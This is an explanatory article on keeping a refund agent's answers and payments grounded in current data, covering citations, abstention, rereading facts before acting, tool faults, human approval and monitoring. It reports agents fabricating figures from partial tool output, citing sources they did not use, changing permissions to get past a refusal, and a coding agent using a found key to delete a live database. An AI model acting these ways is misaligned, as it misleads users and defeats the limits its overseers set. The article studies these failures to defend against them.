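If Vectara's classifier had the error rates in the example, it would flag 650 of 10,000 answers from a model whose true rate was 2%, giving a measured rate of 6.5%. A measured rate of 19.2% would imply a true rate of about 19%. Vectara's classifier may well be more accurate than that, but the low measured rates are hard to interpret without knowing its false alarm rate. False alarms are less likely to account for the high rates.

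### Citations that exist, support and explain an answer

Checking a citation requires a separate test for each of three problems. The cited page may not exist, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim but have had no influence on what the model wrote.

Whether a page exists is the easiest to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, which suggests that the models had invented them. (The archive doesn't hold every page, so some may once have existed.)

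In a separate test, Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, and the share of broken links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, often proposed the same addresses again after the tool rejected them. The retailer can avoid invented links by having its software copy the address from the retrieved passage's record instead of letting the model write it.

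To test whether a citation supports a claim, the software has to compare the claim with the cited page. Suppose the agent writes "30 days" and links to the delivery page, but the figure appears only on another page it retrieved. The answer would pass a check against everything the agent retrieved, but the customer couldn't confirm it from the link. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which evaluates research agents, pairs each sentence with its citation, fetches the cited source and scores the pair on three dimensions.

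#### Whether the model used the source

The third problem is hard to see because the answer and the citation can both look right. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had models answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, a model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

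The citation moved in this way for 14% to 15% of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set of web questions. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The test shows that a model may choose citations by matching words. It doesn't show that 14% of citations would be wrong without the copied words, because those words prompted the change.

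In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They classified an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six small and medium-sized open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

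A classifier that tested whether the passages supported each answer did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory, and three other classifiers also failed. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with what it wrote from memory. This is true in ordinary use, where memory and source often match and no test of support could tell which one an answer came from. It doesn't fully explain the experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. A good groundedness check should have caught the contradiction, so the classifiers were probably also poor at comparing values.

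A customer who wants to confirm an answer only needs the cited page to be correct and to support it. The retailer also needs to know whether the answer came from the page, because an agent that answers from memory won't reflect changes to it. Before launch, the retailer can run a similar test by changing the return window to 37 days in a private copy of the policy and checking whether the agent gives the new figure. The change should be plausible, since one model in Abbas and colleagues' study ignored the new date in 4.6% of cases when it was two to five years from the original and in 16.3% when it was more than a century away.

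### Supported answers from outdated pages

On 25 July, the refund agent's original answer of "60 days" would pass every check described so far. The old returns page exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it. A more accurate groundedness check would only pass the answer more reliably, because it compares the answer with the page and doesn't test whether the page's policy is in force.

Automatic repair can introduce the error. If the model happened to write the correct "30 days" after retrieving only the old page, which says "60 days", a tool that rewrites answers to match their sources would change it to "60 days". Microsoft's documentation has a similar example, in which a user wants the current interest rate and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The tool corrects a draft from 5% to 4.5% but leaves out the date, so a reader can't tell how old the figure is. Microsoft advises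 customers to keep their sources up to date. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company said at launch that the feature doesn't guarantee perfect results.

The retailer therefore needs further tests on the passage behind each claim:

| Test of the old page behind "60 days" | Bought on 10 June | Bought on 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text support the claim? | Yes | Yes |
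| Do its validity dates include the purchase? | No | Yes |
| Is it the version for this purchase? | No, version 4 is | Yes |
| Does it agree with the highest-ranking source? | No, the approved policy gives 30 days | Yes |

The last three tests overlap on purpose. If nobody has entered an end date for the old page, its version number can still show that it is out of date. A staff email that mentions 60 days may have neither a version number nor an end date, but it ranks below the approved policy in the source register.

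Ordinary software can compare dates, versions and ranks exactly, without the false alarms of a language model, provided the recorded values are right. A passage missing any of these should fail the check if the answer could lead to a payment. The software also needs a record of which passage supports which claim, so a single score for all the sources together isn't enough.

### Whether the passages are enough

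Before the model writes anything, the software can check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it, so applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. A delivery page that mentions headphone returns is relevant to the customer's question, but it is insufficient if it gives no time limit.

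The definition deliberately allows the context to contain an incorrect answer, so the old returns page alone would be sufficient for the question about the return window. But contradictory context is insufficient unless it also shows which answer applies. If the agent retrieved both returns pages without their validity dates, a sufficiency check should stop it from answering.

To automate the judgement, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, which is eight mistakes. They also measured how models answered the same questions:

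| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Declined with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

The most quoted number from the research comes from a Google blog post, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, meaning passages that didn't contain enough information to answer. The experiment didn't test document age, though some blogs attribute the increase to outdated documents. The models tested date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

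The two percentages also appear to cover different sets of questions. The paper's charts show results without context for the whole dataset, but split the results with context by whether that context was sufficient. If so, the 66.1% applies only to questions with insufficient context, which may have been harder. *Stale-Document Poisoning*, which deliberately gave models outdated rules, is the better source on that subject.

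The refund agent can use a simpler sufficiency check for common questions, because the retailer has already listed the facts each one needs. If a fact is missing, the software can search again or ask the customer before the model drafts an answer. A language model is more useful for checking sufficiency on unusual questions, because nobody has listed the facts they need.

### When to abstain

If the evidence is still insufficient, the agent should abstain, but models vary greatly in how readily they do. Khan and Bhuyan gave four closely related models the same passages and the same instruction to say "I don't know" when the passages fell short. The models' abstention rates ranged from 15% to 52% of questions.

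Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less often. Joren and colleagues replaced the answers to 400 of 2,000 training examples with "I don't know" and trained a small Mistral model on the full set. On one set of questions, the share the model declined to answer fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient has its own cost. Large models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes by a lucky guess. In slides on the research, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) warn that a strict rule would make a system say "I don't know" too often. Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and answers only when the combined score exceeds a threshold. Two measures describe the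 result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

A higher threshold usually lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy. For some models and datasets, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points at the same coverage, compared with using confidence alone. In one case it made no difference.

The retailer can set the threshold by comparing costs. If a wrong answer costs L and passing the case to staff costs c, the agent should answer when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

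p > 1 − c / L

If staff time costs $6 per question and a wrong answer could cost $120, the agent should answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. Suppose the retailer tests two thresholds on 10,000 questions. At the lower threshold, the agent answers 95% of them and gets 3% of those wrong. At the higher threshold, it answers 80% and gets 1% of those wrong.

| Share answered | Cases for staff | Wrong answers | Total cost if an error costs $120 | Total cost if an error costs $5 |
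|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 285 | $37,200 | $4,425 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 80 | $21,600 | $12,400 |

The stricter setting costs much less for questions about refunds but much more for questions about headphone colours, so the agent needs a different threshold for each kind of question. The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities. If staff find that only 85% of the answers marked "95% certain" are right, the retailer should correct the estimates before using them to decide who gets an answer.

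A lucky guess about a private returns policy shouldn't count in favour of lowering the threshold, because the guess may be wrong after the next policy change.

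## Checking the facts again before the agent acts

A groundedness check tests what the refund agent writes, but not the instructions it sends to other systems. A mistaken $120 payment is harder for staff to correct than a wrong message because the money has already left the account.

Other actions can be harder to undo. A deletion may remove the record that would have shown it was a mistake, and a wrong configuration change can disrupt many other systems within seconds. An agent can also add a caveat to an answer, such as "please confirm this with the store", but it can't qualify a payment this way. If a refund is 60% likely to be right, the agent still sends the full amount.

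The retailer's software should therefore check the facts in the reply and also the facts behind each refund, which are the purchase date, the return window, the amount and whether the retailer has already paid it.

### The gap between reading and acting

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order at step 2 and finds no earlier refund. It then reads the policy, asks for a photo of the box and waits. Meanwhile, the customer phones the shop, and a member of staff pays the refund by hand. At step 20, the agent pays again because it relies on its note of "no earlier refund", which was correct at step 2 but is now out of date.

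Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this gap in AI agents and includes any outside change made during it, whether by an attacker or an ordinary process.

The risk depends on how long the gap lasts and how often the fact changes. With random changes at an average rate r, as in the refresh formula, the chance of at least one during a gap of length t is

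P(changed) = 1 − e^(−rt)

If a stock level changes every ten minutes on average, there is a 39% chance that it will change in the five minutes between the agent's check and its action. For a returns policy that changes every 180 days on average, the chance over the same five minutes is about 0.002%, but it rises to 1.1% if the agent has to wait two days for the customer to send the photo.

Models are poor at judging when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave models conversations in which a user asked another question after a pause. Human annotators had already judged whether the agent should repeat its lookup or rely on the earlier result. On the study's measure of agreement with the annotators, models without timestamps scored about 50%, the same as random guessing, and none scored above 65% even with a timestamp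 on every message. Prompting helped most models only a little, so letting ordinary software decide when to check a fact again is safer.

Ordinary software can have the same problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a major outage in October 2025. It began in the programs that maintain the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program checked that its list of changes was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. By the time it applied the list, another program had applied a much newer one. The old list overwrote the new one, and a clean-up routine then deleted the old list, along with every address for the service in that region. Customers could not open new connections for nearly three hours, and engineers had to repair the system by hand.

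### Rereading and conditional actions

The simplest remedy is for the agent to reread the fact from the system of record just before acting. Searching the index again would not help, because the refund agent would find the same outdated returns page at step 20 that it found at step 2.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested rechecking records before acting on a database with 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In one test where other programs kept changing the records, acting without rechecking was unsafe in 66% of attempts. When the records were reread just before the write, no more than 0.2% of attempts were unsafe in any of the timed tests.

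A very short gap remains between the reread and the write. When the researchers timed every change to fall in that gap, 45.5% of attempts were unsafe, the same as with no reread. A conditional action closes the gap because the database checks a condition and performs the write in a single operation. For example, the retailer's software could mark an order as refunded only if the database still shows it as unrefunded.

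The condition can be strict or specific. Zheng and colleagues compared three versions, none of which allowed an unsafe write in the main tests:

| The action goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that justify the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

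If a customer corrects a phone number while the agent is working, the order's version number changes and a version check blocks a valid refund. A condition that checks specific facts lets the refund through, but it covers only the facts that somebody thought to list. The researchers also tested five hazards that their conditions left out, such as an expired approval. All five got past the conditions, while a version check stopped three. The retailer might use specific conditions for ordinary refunds and add a version check for large ones, where a needless delay matters less.

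The software, not the model, has to store the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software used the number it had stored. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the check passed.

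The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. Small open models retried after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried after 1.6% when they were given the failed condition and the current value.

A retailer can't add conditions to its payment provider's database, but it can give each refund a unique code, which lets the provider recognise a repeated request from the agent and pay only once. The code would not catch the refund that a member of staff paid by phone, unless the staff system used the same one.

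#### Keeping the source and date with the fact

Software can reread a fact only if it knows where the fact came from. Agents often summarise earlier steps to save space, and a summary may keep "60 days" but lose the page and the date. The refund agent's software can instead store each fact as a small record outside the model's text. For the customer who bought headphones on 20 May and asks for a refund on 1 July, it might hold these:

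| Fact | Value | Source | Read at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase date | 20 May | Order database | 1 July, 14:02 |
| Return window | 60 days | Returns policy, version 3, for purchases up to 31 May | 1 July, 14:02 |
| Earlier refund | None | Payment system, 14 of 14 transactions | 1 July, 14:03 |

If the customer sends the photo on 3 July, the software can detect that the third fact is two days old and query the payment system again. The note "14 of 14" also matters because a search that returned only ten of the transactions could have missed an earlier refund.

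### When a tool returns only part of the data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that incomplete results were the most dangerous type of tool fault. They built 30 tasks that required agents to combine files, databases, web requests and calculations, then interfered with one tool call in each run, using nine types of fault. Temporary faults, such as timeouts, cleared half the time on a retry. Other faults lasted, so the agent had to find another way to get the answer or report that it couldn't find one.

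Four models produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded each final answer against the known result. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
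| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| All runs | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a good completion rate doesn't show how safely an agent fails. The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
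|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed data | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with partial data, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, there was nothing for it to cut. On the other hand, none of the four models was among the strongest available in November 2026.

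Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Their figures support this, but the type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%. Much of the rest may depend on the task.

#### Why a refusal is easier to notice

An agent can mistake half a table for a whole one, because it has the right columns and believable numbers, and the tool reports success. Nothing in the rows shows how many others there should have been. A plain refusal such as "Permission denied" can't be mistaken for a sales figure. In an experiment that changed only what the tool returned, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with a plain refusal.

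In 91% of the runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. The study can't show whether repeating it more often would have helped, and in these tests a repeated call returned damaged data again.

Other experiments had similar results. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

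Telling agents to be more careful does little about faults like these. An instruction in Kraishan's prompt to check each result did not change how many faults agents noticed. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, an instruction never to invent values cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the gaps in its data has no signal that it is inventing values.

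#### A monitor and its blind spot

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. Once an error had appeared, the stronger model reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated simple totals. If something looked wrong, the agent could revise its answer once.

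The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The code couldn't help much either, since $32,000 was the correct total of the rows the agent had received. A groundedness check would pass that answer for the same reason.

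The tool has to report whether its results are complete. If a search of the payment system returns "10 of 14 transactions", the software can fetch the rest or stop the refund. This is especially important when checking whether something is missing. The software may find an earlier refund in the first ten transactions, but it has to check all 14 before concluding that the retailer hasn't paid one.

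### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the loss it should prevent is greater than its cost:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the fact is wrong, s is the share of such errors that the check catches, L is the loss from acting on a wrong fact, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay to valid actions.

Suppose the retailer's British branch is about to pay an £80 refund, and there is a 2% chance that the agent has used an outdated rule. If the error would lose the retailer the whole £80, the expected loss is 0.02 × £80 = £1.60. Rereading the policy record might cost a penny and catch 95% of these errors. That would save £1.52 on average, so the software should always do it.

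The case for a staff review is less clear. A review that takes three minutes and costs £1.20 is worthwhile if staff catch 80% of the errors (a saving of £1.28), but not if they catch 60% (£0.96). The order of the checks also matters. After the software has reread the policy, the remaining chance of error is 0.1% and the expected loss is 8p, so a staff review for this error alone would cost more than it saves.

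#### Where expected cost misleads

The rule works for refunds because the retailer pays many of them and small losses average out. It works poorly for irreversible actions, because their worst outcomes are rare and their costs are hard to estimate. Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage folder, and there is a 0.01% chance that it has picked the wrong one. If the loss would be £5,000, the expected loss is 50p, and a £1.20 review seems wasteful. If the folder holds the only copy of the customer database and the loss would be £5 million, the expected loss is £500. The decision depends almost entirely on the size of the loss, which nobody knows. A company that loses its only database also can't rely on later actions to average out the loss. For irreversible actions, the retailer should require a check whatever the formula gives.

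A single outdated fact, such as the return window, can also affect every refund that relies on it. With 500 such refunds a day, the expected loss is still £1.60 each, or £800 in total, but the retailer will actually lose either nothing or £40,000. Checking the rule once each morning would cover all 500 refunds, so the check is far better value than it appears when calculated for a single refund.

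Finally, L depends on whose loss counts. If an outdated rule leads the agent to refuse a valid refund, the customer loses £80 and the retailer appears to save it, so a retailer that counted only its own money would never check its refusals.

### When retrieval fails

Sometimes the software can't reread a fact because the system is down. AWS advises continuing from the model's own knowledge and admitting the uncertainty, with wording such as "I'm working from general knowledge rather than current data". It warns that an agent that depends completely on retrieval will fail whenever retrieval fails.

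Answering from training data with a warning may be enough for a general question about headphones, but it works badly for the return window, because the model has never seen the retailer's private policy. "Usually 30 days, but I can't confirm it" is a guess, and a customer may plan around the number and forget the warning. The software should add the warning rather than leave it to the model, since the models in *AlphaEval* often fell back on old training data without saying so.

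A warning can't recover a mistaken payment, so actions should depend completely on retrieval and wait if it fails.

What the agent does next should depend on the fault. The retailer could adapt the instructions that Kaynar and colleagues gave their monitor:

| Fault | If the agent is answering | If the agent is about to act |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or busy database | Retry once or twice, then say the information is unavailable | Retry the lookup once or twice, then hold the action |
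| Permission denied | Use another approved source or say there is no access | Hold the action and alert staff |
| Partial or malformed data | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable | The same, and hold the action |
| Timeout after sending a payment | Say that the payment's status is unknown | Look up the payment before sending anything again |

The last row is different because a payment may go through even if the confirmation never arrives. An agent that retries without checking first could pay twice.

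A capable agent may also try to get around a refusal. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7% of tasks when it lacked permission to read a file and 81.9% when the researchers let it change the permissions itself. Changing permissions was useful in the test, but in a company the restriction may be deliberate. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The refund agent's account should not have permission to do anything like this, so that when the agent is refused, the case goes to a person.

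### Actions that need a person's approval

The Singapore government's guidance on when to involve a person is among the most detailed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 20 May 2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology authority, recommends approval points for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also suggests that users could add their own, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

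The framework's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, this would require approval for every refund and perhaps every email. But elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more practical for a shop.

One of its case studies shows how to decide what an agent can do alone. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

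The retailer could apply the same approach to refunds:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refund up to $150, with every fact reread and in agreement | The agent |
| Refund above $150, or a customer who disputes the records | The agent prepares the case and staff approve it |
| Case with no written rule, such as the customer who was in hospital | Staff |
| Refunds to many customers at once, or a change to the return window | Staff, and the agent has no access |

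IMDA advises enforcing approval in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The payment system would then reject a $200 refund without valid staff approval.

*When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) presents a model that places checks during long tasks where they should save the most time, based on how long people take to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Because the model places checks to save time, a payment or deletion still needs its own check immediately beforehand.

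### Why approvers miss errors

People who approve the same kind of request repeatedly may look less closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code, done by 400 people over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The AI tools may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But approval of human-written code fell, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

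User review is less reliable when an agent asks for approval too often or gives too little information in each request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

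The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the retailer should expect staff to approve too many refunds.

For the refund agent, the biggest problem may be that the approver sees the same evidence as the agent. Suppose the request reads "Refund $120. Bought 45 days ago, within the 60-day window", with a link to the old returns page. Everything on the screen agrees, so a careful employee could still approve it, much as an engineer at Amazon acted on advice from an outdated wiki. A better request would show the rule that the software has just read from the approved policy:

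| | Agent's evidence | System of record |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase date | 10 June | 10 June |
| Return window | 60 days | **30 days** |
| Last day to return | 9 August | **10 July** |

IMDA suggests tracking how often staff reject or change the agent's requests and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that staff approve everything or that the agent is usually right. The retailer can tell these apart by adding a few requests with known errors, without letting any lead to a real payment.

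Approval also lengthens the gap between reading and acting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. A refund that was valid when the agent asked for approval at 9 a.m. may be a duplicate by the evening. The software should therefore reread the facts after approval and attach its conditions to the payment itself. If nobody is available to approve the refund, IMDA advises denying the action by default. The agent can tell the customer that the case is waiting for staff.

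## Monitoring live agents and responding to grounding failures

Rereading the facts before a payment won't stop every error. The source register may list the wrong page, or a check may pass an answer it should have blocked. The retailer has to notice such errors soon after they start and find everyone affected.

Best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after launch are still at an early stage, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The report is based on a review of 87 papers and workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

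### What to log

For every answer and action, the agent's software should store the evidence behind it. A full record of the mistaken refund on 25 July might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and search query | "Can I still return my headphones?"; "headphones return window" |
| Passages given to the model | Old returns page, version 3, for purchases up to 31 May, last indexed 25 July at 00:10; two delivery pages |
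| Source rank | Help page, below the approved returns policy |
| Claims | Bought on 10 June; 60 days to return; window open until 9 August |
| Check results | Groundedness check passed; no check of validity dates |
| Action | Refund of $120 at 14:06, with its payment code |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt and index |

Suppose the retailer discovers the error that afternoon, and the agent has written 9,000 answers about returns since 1 June. If the log contains only the answers, staff can't tell from it which ones are wrong, because "60 days" is correct for anyone who bought in May. Checking each answer against the order database would take 450 hours at three minutes apiece. If the log also records the page version each answer used, one search finds the 1,400 answers that used version 3.

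Standard logging tools may not record enough for that search. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, makes logging the query text and the retrieved documents optional. If a developer turns them on, each document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, such as "returns-page, 0.84". If the web team later corrected that page without changing its identifier, anyone checking the log entry would find the corrected page, with the 30-day rule. The retailer therefore has to add the version, validity dates and time of the last refresh to the log.

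OpenTelemetry also warns that queries and tool results may contain sensitive information. The retailer can limit how much it stores by logging version numbers and keeping the text of each version in a separate archive. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for LinkedIn's support agent, in which each refresh creates a new dated snapshot of the help content and leaves the previous one in storage.

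Gaps in the evidence also make errors harder to diagnose. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that diagnoses replies from an assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. At first, the software could not classify 900 of 2,174 replies. For 684 of these, it had no verdict on whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. After the researchers revised that test, 309 replies remained unclassified.

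### Six measures and their weaknesses

With these records, the retailer can calculate six measures each day:

stale share = retrieved passages past their freshness limit / retrieved passages

superseded share = answers resting on a superseded version / answers

unsourced share = answers with no approved source / answers

unsupported-claim rate = claims that fail the groundedness check / claims checked

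abstention rate = questions declined or passed to staff / questions received

correction time = time of the first correct answer − time the source changed

A version counts as superseded only if a newer one covers the case. Every measure has a blind spot, and people can improve every figure without improving the agent:

| Measure | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale share | Wrong pages that the software indexed recently | Loosen the limits, or renew pages without reading them |
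| Superseded share | Old versions that nobody has marked as replaced | Leave end dates blank |
| Unsourced share | Errors in approved sources | Approve more sources |
| Unsupported-claim rate | Faithful answers from outdated pages | Make answers shorter and vaguer |
| Abstention rate | Whether the agent was right to abstain | Let the agent guess |
| Correction time | Changes that nobody reported | Start the clock when someone edits the page |

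The stale share covers retrieved passages because an outdated page does no harm until a search returns it. tianpan.co's *The Knowledge Half-Life Problem* similarly recommends tracking the age of documents in search results as well as in the index.

The starting point matters most when measuring correction time. The 30-day rule took effect on 1 June, so by 25 July the correction time had reached 54 days. If the retailer instead counted from when someone corrected the old page, the same failure might appear to last one night. The count should stop only when the agent answers several wordings of the question correctly, because a single correct answer can be luck.

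The unsupported-claim rate is reliable only if its checker is accurate. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations. The automatic judges that scored the repaired answers also agreed poorly with one another. The retailer should compare the checker's verdicts with those of its human reviewers before relying on a trend in the rate.

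#### Outdated evidence and outdated answers

An agent with an old version in its evidence can still answer correctly. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tested agents on support tickets under changing company policies. On one ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four old versions of a policy still passed all 14 attempts. The superseded share is therefore a warning sign, and the retailer needs to separately count the wrong answers that outdated evidence caused.

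Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, give a precise test for this. An answer is a freshness error if it meets both conditions:

answer ≠ truth at T, and answer = truth at T_eff

T is the time of the answer, and T_eff is when the software last refreshed the facts behind it, taking the earliest time if they were refreshed at different times. If the answer matches the truth at neither T nor T_eff, the test classes it as a reasoning error. On 180 questions about software licences at a simulated company, turning off scheduled refreshes for 28 days raised freshness errors from 4 to 45.

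The test would misclassify the refund error as a reasoning error, although the model read the page correctly. The software last refreshed the old returns page at 00:10 on 25 July, when the correct window for a purchase on 10 June was already 30 days. "60 days" was therefore wrong both at that refresh and when the agent answered. The misclassification occurs because the sources in the simulation are always right and only the copies fall behind. The retailer needs a third category, source error, for answers that match a page that was itself wrong for the case.

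#### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A falling error rate may only mean that the agent abstains more often. Suppose the retailer's customers ask 10,000 questions a month:

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong answers | 270 | 140 |
| Error rate | 3% | 2% |
| Correct answers | 8,730 | 6,860 |

The error rate has fallen by a third, but 1,870 fewer customers got a correct answer. The agent may have stopped trying to answer difficult questions.

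*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for T-Tech's support agent, which handles questions about a referral programme. Removing training examples that contained hallucinations reduced the share of text answers with a suspected hallucination from 19.5% to 13.6%, but the share of conversations in which the agent gave a text answer also fell, from 70.5% to 60.2%. Together, these figures imply that the share of conversations with an answer free of suspected hallucinations fell from about 57% to 52%. A version trained by a different method lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6% and answered in more conversations (88.9%).

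### Test questions with known answers

The retailer can put a set of test questions to the live agent every day, using test accounts so that no money moves. Unlike tests before launch, these also cover any changes to the index, prompt or model since then. For 25 July, the set might include these:

| Test customer | Correct response on 25 July | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on 10 June | The window closed on 10 July | Old rule applied to a new purchase |
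| Bought on 31 May | The window is open until 30 July | New rule applied to an old purchase |
| Bought on 20 July | The window is open until 19 August | Needless refusal or abstention |
| Bought on 10 June, in hospital when the window closed | Passes the case to staff | Decision without a written rule |

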